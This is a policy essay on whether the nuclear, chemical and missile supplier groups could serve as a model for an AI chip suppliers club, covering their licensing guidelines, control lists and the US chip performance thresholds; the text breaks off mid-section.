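# Nuclear, chemical and missile supplier groups as a model for an AI chip suppliers club

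## The three supplier groups and the states that make AI chips

A supplier group is an informal group of exporting states that coordinate their export controls. Three such groups deal with weapons of mass destruction and the means to deliver them: the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons, and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Members agree on guidelines for judging proposed sales and on a control list of items that need a licence. Each government then applies both through its own law. A chip suppliers club would be a similar group of states that make AI chips, the memory used with them or the machines that produce them. The club is hypothetical, but the youngest of the three groups is 39 years old, so there is a long record to compare it with.

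### Export licences and dual-use items

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer in another country. Most goods don't need one, but if an item is on the government's control list, the exporter must apply to its own government before shipping and state what the item is, who will receive it and what the buyer wants it for. Officials can approve the application, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as a ban on resale by the buyer. Shipping without a required licence is an offence. The requirement usually covers software and know-how as well as physical goods, so emailing a blueprint abroad can need a licence too.

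A dual-use item is a good, material, program or technology with both civilian and weapons uses. Thiodiglycol, a standard example, is an ingredient in inks and dyes but is one chemical step away from mustard gas. Governments can't sensibly ban trade in such items but don't want to leave it unregulated, so they review sales one by one. AI chips are also dual-use, because the processors that train a model for a hospital could train one for an army equally well.

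The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) distinguishes export controls from sanctions. Export controls have traditionally applied to every destination and served shared security aims, whereas sanctions single out one state or buyer to change its behaviour. US restrictions on advanced semiconductors, which have widened step by step since 2018, have features of both because they are legally export controls but target China.

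### How the three groups began

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. Suppliers saw that civilian nuclear trade could help a country build a bomb, and in 1975 seven of them began meeting in London: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. The Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear exporters formed in 1971, already existed, but its job was to interpret the export clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty under which most states renounced nuclear weapons. The London meetings could also include suppliers that had not joined the treaty, such as France.

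The group published its guidelines in 1978. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG, 2026) describes the years from then until 1991 as inactive, although the guidelines stayed in place. Iraq's secret weapons programme prompted the members to resume work. Iraq had bought uncontrolled dual-use items and used them to build equipment that the guidelines covered, so in 1992 the members added a second set of guidelines for dual-use goods. The NSG now has 48 members. Its lists include nuclear material, reactors, enrichment plants and industrial goods that could help someone build a weapon.

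The Australia Group was also a response to weapons made with legally traded goods. In early 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran, and that it had obtained at least some of the ingredients and materials through legitimate trade. Several governments responded by controlling exports of the chemicals concerned. But their controls differed from country to country, and the Australia Group says it soon became clear that people were trying to get round them. Australia proposed a joint effort in April 1985, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance*, and fifteen countries and the European Commission met in Brussels that June.

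That group has since grown to 42 countries plus the European Union. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) traces how its scope grew. After it emerged in the late 1980s that a network of Western suppliers had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, governments tightened their controls on chemicals considerably. The group extended its scope to biological weapons from 1991, and later to manufacturing equipment, software and measures against terrorists. It now keeps five lists, which cover precursor chemicals, chemical plant equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens.

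The MTCR arose more from growing worry than from a single shock. The United States had applied its own controls to some missile technology since 1982, and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* credits it with leading the effort to bring in other countries. In 1987 the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) formed the group to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. In 1992 the group extended this aim to missiles for chemical and biological weapons. The MTCR has 35 members, known as partners. It concentrates on rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, and also covers their parts, materials, software and technology. It does not cover manned aircraft.

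Six governments helped to found both the NSG and the MTCR, counting West Germany and Germany as one. Each of the three groups started with between seven and fifteen countries and admitted its other members later. For chemicals and missiles, countries had national controls before they coordinated them. The founders of the Australia Group, for example, already had export controls and were trying to make them match.

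Chip controls are at a comparable stage now. A fourth supplier group, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods, including semiconductors. Since 2022 its members have failed to agree on several major additions to its lists, in part because Russia, a member, has used its veto. SIPRI reports that some states discussed semiconductor controls there anyway and then adopted them as national and EU rules. Several states therefore have national controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, but no working forum can turn these into a common list.

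### What the groups have in common

None of the three groups is a treaty. The MTCR calls itself an informal political understanding and imposes no legal obligations on its partners. The NSG's guidelines aren't legally binding either, although members commit to applying them through national legislation.

None of the groups issues licences. An exporter in Lyon, for example, applies to the French government, which decides. The NSG takes no collective decisions on applications and has no mechanism for limiting supply. The MTCR has no provisions for checking compliance, and if one partner doubts what another is doing, the two governments discuss it.

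Decisions on the guidelines, the lists and new members require consensus, so a single objection is enough to block a change.

The groups also have very few staff. The NSG has no formal secretariat and no general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna circulates the documents and keeps the official record, the United States runs the system for sharing information, and Germany's export control office hosts the website. France handles the papers for the MTCR. The Australia Group comes closest to having its own organisation, with a head of secretariat and a few policy officers inside the Australian foreign ministry. Australia is the permanent chair. Brockmann thinks that having one state in this role can keep the work streamlined, but that the other members might leave everything to Australia.

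A group like this is therefore easy to set up and can start quickly. Australia took about two months to get from a proposal to a first meeting, and no parliament had to ratify anything. The drawback is that the group can't stop a member that chooses to sell.

### How an AI chip is made, and where

An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple multiplications in parallel, which make up most of the computation in training and running an AI model. Making one takes several steps, and different countries are strong in different steps.

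The first step in making an AI chip is design. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design the circuits in software and leave the manufacturing to others. Google and Amazon do the same for the chips they design for their own data centres. The leading suppliers of the design software, Synopsys and Cadence, are also American.

The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry builds the circuit in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, its machines lay down a film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto the coating and etch away the parts of the film that the pattern leaves uncovered. A modern processor needs dozens of layers and takes months to make.

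TSMC of Taiwan dominates this step, with 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's market research release *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9%, SMIC of China 5.4%, UMC of Taiwan 3.9% and GlobalFoundries of the United States 3.2%. Of the ten largest foundries, those headquartered in Taiwan together had roughly 78% of the market, and those headquartered in China had between 8 and 9%.

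For AI chips the concentration is almost certainly higher than that. Foundry revenue includes display drivers, power chips and much else that has nothing to do with AI models. Orders for AI server processors filled TSMC's advanced lines during the quarter, while SMIC owed its growth to parts for PCs and to the lesser chips that sit around an AI processor. TSMC itself earned 79% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter from its more advanced processes, those of 7 nanometres and below, as 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*, reported. (The nanometre figures are names of generations more than measurements; smaller is newer.)

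TSMC does have rivals in making the most advanced chips. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC. The United States and South Korea thus each have a company that can make very advanced chips in its own factories, though releasing the first 2-nanometre laptop or phone processors doesn't show that either company could supply the volumes Nvidia needs. TSMC seems well aware of its position. In October, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cited supply chain sources who thought the company was asserting its bargaining power more openly in its earnings call. TSMC's leverage over its customers would not automatically pass to Taiwan's government in a negotiation about export rules, but it would be hard to exclude from the talks.

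A chipmaker's headquarters is only a rough guide to which country controls its exports, because the country a chip leaves is ordinarily the one that licenses it. Taiwan's TSMC, for example, now also makes advanced chips in Arizona.

AI processors need data delivered quickly, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another, wired vertically and placed right beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* puts SK hynix at 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and the American company Micron at 18% (the sum is 101% because of rounding). Samsung may already have overtaken SK hynix. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that the investment bank Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter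 HBM sales of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. Which of the two leads hardly matters for a suppliers club, because both are South Korean and apply to Seoul for licences when they export from South Korea.

The next step is packaging, in which a factory mounts the processor and several HBM stacks side by side on a slab of silicon with very dense wiring, so that they work as one device. Ordinary packaging is widespread and has fairly low margins, but this advanced kind is scarcer. Taiwan's TSMC leads in it too, so it both makes the circuits of a typical Nvidia processor and assembles the processor with its Korean memory.

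AI chip production depends on chipmaking equipment. Lithography machines project the circuit patterns, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest layers. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells EUV machines. The tools for depositing films, etching and inspection come mostly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Japanese firms are also strong in the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography.

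ASML in turn depends on Germany for its mirrors and lasers. Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so the machine steers it with mirrors in a vacuum. Zeiss makes the mirrors, and no other firm sells any as smooth. Trumpf, another German company, builds the lasers that produce the light by hitting droplets of molten tin.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI chip supply chain with the nuclear one. Each dual-use item on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three. This is a good reason to think a chip club could work with far fewer members than the NSG's 48. However, a count of firms at one moment is little help in estimating how long a determined newcomer would need to join them.

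### Who could belong to a club

Six governments each have at least one of these steps carried out on their territory or by their companies, at a scale that would be hard to replace.

| Candidate | What it holds | Member of the NSG, Australia Group and MTCR |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design and design software; etching, film and inspection tools; Micron's memory; Intel's factories | All three |
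| Taiwan | Most advanced fabrication and packaging | None |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory; Samsung's foundry | All three |
| Netherlands | EUV lithography machines | All three |
| Japan | Film, etching and coating tools; chipmaking chemicals | All three |
| Germany | Mirrors and lasers for EUV machines | All three |

Five of the six states have worked together in the three supplier groups for decades, but Taiwan, which matters most for fabrication, has never been a member of any of them.

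China is the awkward case because it could be either a member of a chip club or the reason for having one, depending on the club's aim. SMIC makes AI processors that the Chinese company Huawei designs, so China is a supplier. It belongs to the NSG, but its applications to the Australia Group and the MTCR stalled because members were concerned about its proliferation record.

A club could deny chips and chipmaking equipment to named countries. US controls do this with China, and the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would have partner states do the same with their own equipment exports. Alternatively, a club could supply any buyer that accepts agreed safeguards. Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, for example, a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of AI.

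## Common guidelines: how members decide whether to refuse an export

Whichever aim a chip club chose, its members would need common rules for deciding when to refuse a sale. Each of the three supplier groups has guidelines with such rules, which differ mainly in what an official should do when the buyer's purpose isn't clear.

### The MTCR's presumption of denial

The MTCR's control list has two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and drones above a set range and payload, their main subsystems (such as rocket stages), and the facilities that produce them. Category II covers the other items on the list, mostly parts, materials and equipment, many of which have other uses.

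For Category I items, the partners apply a presumption of denial, meaning a government refuses the application unless there are strong reasons to approve it. The MTCR guidelines apply this presumption to exports "regardless of their purpose", so a rocket for launching weather satellites faces the same presumption as a ballistic missile. The partners treat the two alike because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead. A government may still approve a Category I export on "rare occasions", but first the buyer's government must give binding promises about use and resale, and the exporting government must take responsibility for ensuring that the item is used only as stated.

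The rule for facilities that produce Category I items is stricter. Partners don't export these facilities at all "until further notice", a ban that was already in the MTCR's *Guidelines for Sensitive Missile-Relevant Transfers*, which took effect in 1993. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a brief by Tom Karako of the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a country that buys a missile factory, rather than just a missile, becomes a new supplier.

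For Category II items, officials decide case by case. They weigh six factors: general concerns about proliferation, the recipient's missile and space programmes, how much the item could add to a delivery system, the stated use and the recipient's promises about it, relevant treaties, and the risk that terrorists get the item. The presumption of denial still applies to anything on the list, and to any missile, listed or not, if the government judges that the buyer intends to use it to deliver weapons of mass destruction. The final decision is the exporting government's "sole and sovereign judgement".

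### The Australia Group's licensing factors

Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), a member refuses an export if it judges that the buyer intends the goods for a chemical or biological weapons programme or for terrorism, or that there is a significant risk of diversion, meaning that the goods go to another user or are put to another use. The group has no presumption for or against approving an export.

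Officials consider eight factors in reaching that judgement, several of which concern the people in the transaction more than the goods. They check whether any of the parties has taken part in secret or illegal purchasing. They also check whether another government has already refused the end user, whether the end user has diverted an earlier delivery, and whether it can store the goods safely. If a distributor or broker is involved, officials consider whether it can produce a genuine certificate that names the final user. They also look at the recipient state's chemical and biological activities, whether the stated use makes sense, and how well the recipient and any transit countries run their own export controls. The last two factors are treaties and the risk of terrorism.

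Thiodiglycol is used to make both ink and mustard gas. If a dye factory orders its usual yearly amount through its usual distributor, nearly every factor favours approval. If a newly registered trading company orders the same amount of the chemical and can't name the final user, several factors count against approval.

Members can speed up licensing for destinations whose non-proliferation records they judge to be consistently excellent. As in the MTCR, each government decides for itself. Under another rule, members shouldn't let anyone get round the guidelines by buying a whole plant designed to make a chemical or biological agent or a controlled ingredient.

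### The NSG's Non-Proliferation Principle

For specifically nuclear goods, such as reactors and enriched uranium, the NSG relies mostly on conditions that the buyer's country must meet, above all safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1994 the members added a further test, the Non-Proliferation Principle. Under the NSG's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2016), this principle overrides all other provisions, and a supplier should approve a transfer only when it is satisfied that the transfer would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. The NSG explains that the principle is for the rare cases in which a state has joined the right treaties but may not keep to them. Iraq, for example, had secretly worked on a bomb while it was a party to the NPT.

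The NSG's principle reverses the burden of proof in the Australia Group's test. Suppose an official finds no evidence of a weapons programme but can't rule one out. An Australia Group official can approve the sale because nothing points to a significant risk, but an NSG official should refuse it because a lack of evidence is not enough to satisfy the principle. With an MTCR Category I item, the official would normally refuse even if the buyer's purpose were plainly peaceful.

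The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is less strict about industrial goods with nuclear uses than about plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, which can produce bomb material. For the industrial goods, *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-related Dual-use Equipment, Materials, Software and Related Technology* (2019) calls for members to refuse exports that carry an "unacceptable risk of diversion" and lists nine factors to weigh, which overlap heavily with the Australia Group's. For enrichment and reprocessing plants, the buyer's country must meet at least six criteria, including full compliance with the NPT. Suppliers of established enrichment technology should also avoid sharing design and manufacturing know-how, so that the buyer can run the plant but not copy it.

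Refusals are rare. The Nuclear Suppliers Group reports that its members have refused listed items to only a few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals involved states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards.

### Catch-all controls

A control list has to be precise, or exporters can't tell whether they need a licence. For this reason, the NSG words its dual-use list narrowly, to cover only items that are significant and controllable. But a buyer can avoid the controls by ordering a pump just below the listed specification, or a product nobody thought to list.

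A catch-all control requires a licence for unlisted items, which would otherwise need none, when the exporter knows or is told that they may be used for a weapons programme. If officials have intelligence about a buyer, they inform the exporter, who must then get a licence. If the exporter finds out first, it tells the authorities, who decide whether to require one.

The NSG added its catch-all in 2004 to give national authorities a legal basis for controlling sales of unlisted goods. Iraq had already shown how much a determined buyer could do with such goods. Without a catch-all, officials might know where an unlisted machine was going and have no power to stop the sale. The MTCR's 1993 guidelines had no catch-all clause, but the current ones do.

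### How the United States reread the rule on drones

The MTCR's presumption of denial is the strongest default in the three sets of guidelines, apart from the ban on production facilities, and the United States has tested how strictly it limits exports. Large military drones such as the Reaper and the Global Hawk exceed the MTCR's range and payload limits, so they fall into Category I alongside cruise missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) lists France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, all MTCR partners, as countries to which the United States has exported Category I drones. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) reports that the United States had turned down requests from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates for large drones that can be armed. China, which is not a partner, was meanwhile selling drones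 of this class.

From 2017 the United States asked the other partners to relax the rule. In March 2018 it proposed moving slower drones into Category II, and over the next two years it argued for this at five meetings of technical experts and two plenaries. Some partners would not agree, so the rule did not change. On 24 July 2020 the United States announced that it would apply the change on its own, treating selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II.

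*The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020), written while Christopher Ford was an assistant secretary of state, was the official defence. Ford argued that a presumption of denial must be open to rebuttal, or it would be a ban, and that the MTCR comes close to a ban only for production facilities. According to Ford, most partners and observers had wrongly treated the presumption as a prohibition, and partners had said little about any cases in which they thought it was rebutted. He said the new policy would set out some such cases and officials would still examine every sale.

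Ford was right about the wording. But the guidelines also limit Category I approvals to rare occasions, which is hard to reconcile with deciding in advance that the presumption fails for a whole class of drones.

President Biden kept the 2020 policy and, in January 2025, in his last weeks in office, signed a memorandum extending it beyond drones. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025) describes how officials gained more flexibility to approve exports of Category I missiles and space rockets as well as drones, but only to certain partners with strong export controls. On 15 September 2025, the State Department under President Trump announced that it would review drone exports in much the same way as exports of crewed fighter aircraft. The MTCR doesn't cover crewed aircraft, so this change takes large drones out of the presumption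 of denial altogether, even though the MTCR's list names drones. Kuramitsu's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (2025) cites a Reuters report that the change would open the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reaper-type drones.

The presumption did restrain American sales for a long time. The United States spent about three years trying to change the rule by agreement before it acted alone, and it still based its case on the text. Officials may have slowed sales further. Karako of CSIS complains that the State Department's non-proliferation offices wrote the instructions for the 2020 policy, and that these instructions added delays and conditions. But once a government had decided to sell, its partners could not stop it.

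The ban on production facilities has lasted better, since both the 2020 policy and the January 2025 memorandum kept it. This may be because a flat ban leaves less to interpret, or because fewer buyers were asking for whole factories. Karako now wants the United States to help allies such as Japan and Australia build missile plants.

Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, whom Kimball quotes, said the 2020 decision would allow other countries to ignore international restraints. She also doubted that it would win much business, because the market was moving towards smaller drones to which the presumption had never applied. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that softer rules for drones could later justify softer rules for conventionally armed missiles, and the January 2025 memorandum did extend to missiles.

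Karako thinks the presumption of denial itself did the damage, because American refusals encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to develop their own industries and left other buyers to China, which attaches fewer conditions. The disagreement is largely about whether buyers can go elsewhere. Buyers of EUV machines currently can't, so a presumption of denial would lose the club far fewer sales than it lost American drone makers. It would still give refused buyers a reason to develop their own machines.

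US chip controls already use presumptions of denial, and Washington has changed those too. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses American dual-use exports, moved Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and less advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China and Macau in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave, and the presumption of denial still applies to the same chips shipped to China from a third country.

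### A draft for chips

A chip club could combine rules from all three groups. The draft below is hypothetical and leaves the exact thresholds open.

| Export to a country outside the club | Default | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Factories and know-how for building EUV lithography machines | No exports | MTCR ban on Category I production facilities |
| EUV machines; very large clusters of leading AI chips | Presumption of denial | MTCR Category I |
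| Smaller orders of leading AI chips; high-bandwidth memory; other advanced chipmaking equipment | Case-by-case review | Australia Group factors |
| Consumer graphics cards; older chips; a handful of leading chips for one buyer | No review, unless a catch-all control applies | Unlisted goods in all three groups |

The MTCR's rules apply to exports to every destination, including other members. A chip club could not adopt the same approach, because a presumption of denial between members would stop the production the club depends on. TSMC and Samsung need Dutch machines to make advanced chips, and Nvidia needs Korean memory. Members would need something like the Australia Group's fast licensing for exports to one another, and Taiwan would need the same treatment whether or not it joined the club.

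The club's aim would determine which buyers face the presumption of denial. None of the three existing sets of guidelines names a target country. To deny chips to China, the club would have to name it or write criteria that fit only China, and apply the presumption to China and to buyers likely to resell chips there. If the club instead wanted to supply anyone who accepts safeguards, it would apply the presumption to buyers who refuse them, wherever they are.

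### Two orders

Suppose a cloud company in a Gulf state outside the club orders 100,000 leading AI chips for one data centre. The size of the order triggers the presumption of denial, so the official needs strong reasons to approve it. Some of the Australia Group's factors favour approval. The stated use makes sense, because cloud companies need chips in such numbers, and if the chipmaker sells directly, no broker is involved. Nobody could divert all the chips unnoticed, but a loss of just 1% would be 1,000 chips, so the official would want to know how well the state polices its own exports.

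Ownership also matters. Under the January 2026 US rule, a buyer outside China whose headquarters or parent company is in China still faces a presumption of denial, according to a legal note on JD Supra. But knowing who owns a data centre isn't enough to establish who uses it, because the cloud company rents its chips by the hour to customers who may be anywhere. A certificate naming the company as end user would be accurate but would not identify who was training models there.

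A club focused on denial could approve the order if the Gulf government promised to keep out the named country's firms, both as owners and as tenants, and the supplier could verify that it did. A club focused on safeguards could approve it if the state accepted inspections. Without such promises, both should refuse. The drone case suggests that members would be under heavy pressure to decide that the presumption of denial had been overcome, since the order would be worth billions of dollars and other suppliers might be ready to take it. The club should agree in advance on which reasons are strong enough to overcome the presumption, which the MTCR never did.

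Suppose a university in the same country orders 200 of these chips for its computer science department. This order goes to case-by-case review and should pass quickly, because the buyer is well known, the use is plausible, and 200 chips are far too few to train a leading model in a reasonable time. An official might ask whether the department works for the armed forces and whether it rents out spare capacity.

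Repeated small orders are a harder problem, since 500 orders of 200 chips add up to 100,000. The groups' factors are designed for judging one sale at a time. Officials consider the recipient's existing capabilities, but the factors don't require a running total of sales. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a US framework from January 2025 would have had officials presume approval until a country's purchases reached an allocation, and refuse after that. If several states supplied the chips, they would have to share their approvals to keep a common count.

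### Where the factors give no clear answer

The factors work best when the buyer has a fixed purpose, even a secret one. A company that orders thiodiglycol intends to make either ink or mustard gas, and an investigator may be able to find out which. But a company that orders AI chips may not have decided what it will run on them. The NSG asks end users to state how and where they will use dual-use goods. A data centre's use could change within hours of such a statement, although its location would stay the same for years.

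It is also unclear which uses officials should look for. The Australia Group can point to treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, and the NSG to the NPT, but no comparable treaty defines a forbidden use of AI. Members could agree to refuse chips for nuclear weapons design, but would probably disagree about military logistics, police surveillance or a very capable civilian model. This would weaken catch-all controls most, because a shop that sells graphics cards can't report suspicious purposes unless it has been told which ones count.

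The MTCR is the most useful precedent because its partners largely judge Category I items by what they can do rather than by their purpose. A chip club could likewise judge chips by their computing power. It would then face the problem Ford described with drones, where a limit chosen for dangerous systems gradually comes to cover ordinary ones as the technology improves.

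## Control lists: which items are covered and how they are kept current

A chip club that judged chips by their computing power would need a written threshold above which chips require a licence. The threshold would also have to cover products designed after it was set. The supplier groups have tried several ways of setting such thresholds.

### Lists by purpose and lists by specification

The NSG has two lists. Its Trigger List covers nuclear material and goods "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, such as reactors, enrichment plants and their components. According to the NSG's account of its own work, reissued in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), members ask whether a candidate item was designed or prepared to process, use or produce special fissionable material, which means plutonium and certain kinds of uranium.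 Exporting such an item triggers a requirement for safeguards in the receiving country, hence the list's name. The entries are illustrative, and notes and a second annex help governments interpret them, so an official can assess an unfamiliar centrifuge part by its purpose.

That reasoning fails for a precision machine tool, whose maker designed it to cut metal for any customer. The Dual-Use List is therefore definitive, and it covers an item only if the item fits a detailed technical description, such as a given strength of steel or cutting accuracy. An exporter can compare a product with those figures without knowing anything about bombs.

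The Missile Technology Control Regime's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines terms that cover progressively wider ranges of items. "Specially designed" for a missile means that an item has no other use. "Designed or modified" also covers items with other uses, such as a titanium-coated pump designed for a missile that could also move corrosive liquids in a factory. "Usable in" is broader still and covers anything suitable for a missile, whatever its maker intended.

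The wording of a chip control list would matter as much as its numerical thresholds. A list of chips "specially designed" for training AI models would cover very little, because the same processors run weather simulations, while a list of chips "usable" for training would cover gaming cards. The US list combines a technical specification with a test of purpose. It exempts less powerful chips that the maker has not "designed or marketed" for data centres. The word "marketed" lets officials consider the maker's sales material as well as the chip's design.

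### The missile threshold and its trade-off

The MTCR's Category I covers missiles that can carry a payload of at least 500 kg, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, to a range of at least 300 km. A missile flies farther with a lighter warhead, so a seller could quote whichever pair of figures kept the missile out of Category I. The annex therefore requires governments to take this trade-off into account.

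A hypothetical missile has 800 kg of structure and engine, 3,000 kg of propellant and a 700 kg warhead. Its speed when the propellant runs out equals the exhaust speed times the natural logarithm of the ratio of launch mass to remaining mass. With an exhaust speed of 1,450 metres per second, set low to allow for losses to gravity and air resistance, the missile reaches 1,450 × ln(4,500 ÷ 1,500), or about 1,593 metres per second. Its maximum range is roughly the square of that speed divided by the acceleration of gravity, or 259 km.

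With a 500 kg warhead, the missile reaches 1,450 × ln(4,300 ÷ 1,300), or about 1,735 metres per second, and flies 307 km. It therefore belongs in Category I, even though the maker can truthfully advertise a range below 300 km.

The annex's definition of range closes other gaps. Officials assume full tanks, no wind and the trajectory that takes a rocket farthest. They ignore operating restrictions, so a seller can't avoid controls by limiting range in software. For a drone, they count the one-way distance, even if the customer plans to fly it back.

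Makers can still design missiles to fall just below the threshold. Russia advertises the export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg, a little under both limits. The MTCR partly addresses this with a second tier, Category II, which covers rockets that can fly 300 km with a lighter payload.

### Which items to list, and what to do about components

The Australia Group publishes four factors that its members consider when they add, change or remove an entry:

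- whether anyone has used, made or sought the item for chemical or biological weapons
- whether it has significant potential for such use
- whether controlling it would hinder the spread or use of these weapons
- whether governments could implement and enforce the control at reasonable economic and administrative cost

The factors aren't exhaustive or binding, but they let outsiders see the kind of reasoning behind a listing. A chip club could adopt the last two almost unchanged. A cluster of leading chips would do well on both, since few companies make the chips and each sale is large. A gaming card would do badly on enforcement, because shops sell it to individuals. The club would need to replace the two factors about weapons.

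Control lists also have to deal with controlled parts inside unlisted products. Under the Australia Group's rule, members should not let the export of an unlisted product defeat the guidelines if a controlled component is the product's principal element and the buyer could feasibly remove it or use it for something else. Officials weigh the quantity, value and know-how involved. The MTCR is stricter about its most sensitive goods, which it calls Category I. It treats a whole system as Category I if the system contains a Category I item, unless that item cannot be separated, removed or duplicated.

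Chips are nearly always shipped inside other products. The Australia Group's test would cover a server with eight AI chips, because the chips make up most of its value and a technician can remove them. It would probably not cover a car with a processor for driver assistance.

The United States first dealt with this problem by controlling any other listed product that met its chip thresholds, and left exporters to work out which products those were. One commenter told the government that the new rules affected tens of millions of individual components, programs and other items. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the general clause with named paragraphs in nine entries of the US list. A club would do well to start with named products, because each member's customs officers would otherwise have to interpret a general clause.

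### How fast the groups revise their lists

In 2010 the NSG began a fundamental review of both its lists to catch up with technology. Experts met regularly for three years, and the members adopted the resulting 54 amendments in 2013. They also set up a Technical Experts Group to keep the lists current. This group meets only when the NSG's Consultative Group refers a question to it, and it can recommend changes but not make them.

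The Australia Group has updated its lists more steadily. It revised them in 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Australia Group Updates Export Control Lists, Talks Enforcement* (2024). Statements from its chair then announced updates and new items (Australia Group, 2025) and further updates (Australia Group, 2026). Brockmann considers it the most consistent of the export control groups at agreeing on list changes. Its procedure probably helps, because licensing and policy officials decide on most changes at their own meeting, usually without further approval from the plenary, and a permanent body of technical experts follows new technology.

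A new edition of a control list can change very little. The MTCR's 82-page annex of March 2024 marks one changed entry, for maraging steel, a very strong alloy.

Russia's veto has helped to block major additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists since 2022, but smaller, routine changes still get through. The Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025) reports that the group published its lists on 5 December 2025 with a summary of recent changes, and the group's chair mentioned a briefing on list changes for outside states.

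There are reasons to update control lists slowly. Brockmann points out that it is hard to write a good entry for a technology whose characteristics are still changing, and that governments may not want to restrict scientific cooperation or lose business before they have assessed the risk together. Many prefer to rely on catch-all controls in the meantime. This policy is reasonable for a new kind of bioreactor but less convincing for AI chips, because the leading products are few, publicly known and already under national controls.

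### Measuring an AI chip

The US control measure for chips is total processing performance (TPP). It counts multiply-accumulate operations, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. These make up most of the work in an AI model. A chip can do more of them per second if each number has fewer bits, so the measure multiplies speed by bit length to make the results comparable:

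TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

The formula has a factor of 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Data sheets already include it, so an exporter multiplies the advertised speed by the bit length. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), if a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. Speeds that depend on sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros, don't count. The exporter must also use the theoretical maximum, as with a missile's range, whatever the customer plans to do.

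Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. At 8 bits its TPP is the same, because the chip is twice as fast but the bit length is half as long. The H100's data sheet gives 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but that figure includes sparsity. Without sparsity, the speed is 989.5 trillion and the TPP is 15,832.

A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor silicon in square millimetres. It is about 6.0 for the A100, which has an area of 826 square millimetres, and about 19.4 for the H100, which has an area of 814.

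### Chips designed to fall below the thresholds

The US rule of October 2022 controlled chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Link speed matters because training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly. The A100 had a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the thresholds appear to have been chosen to cover it.

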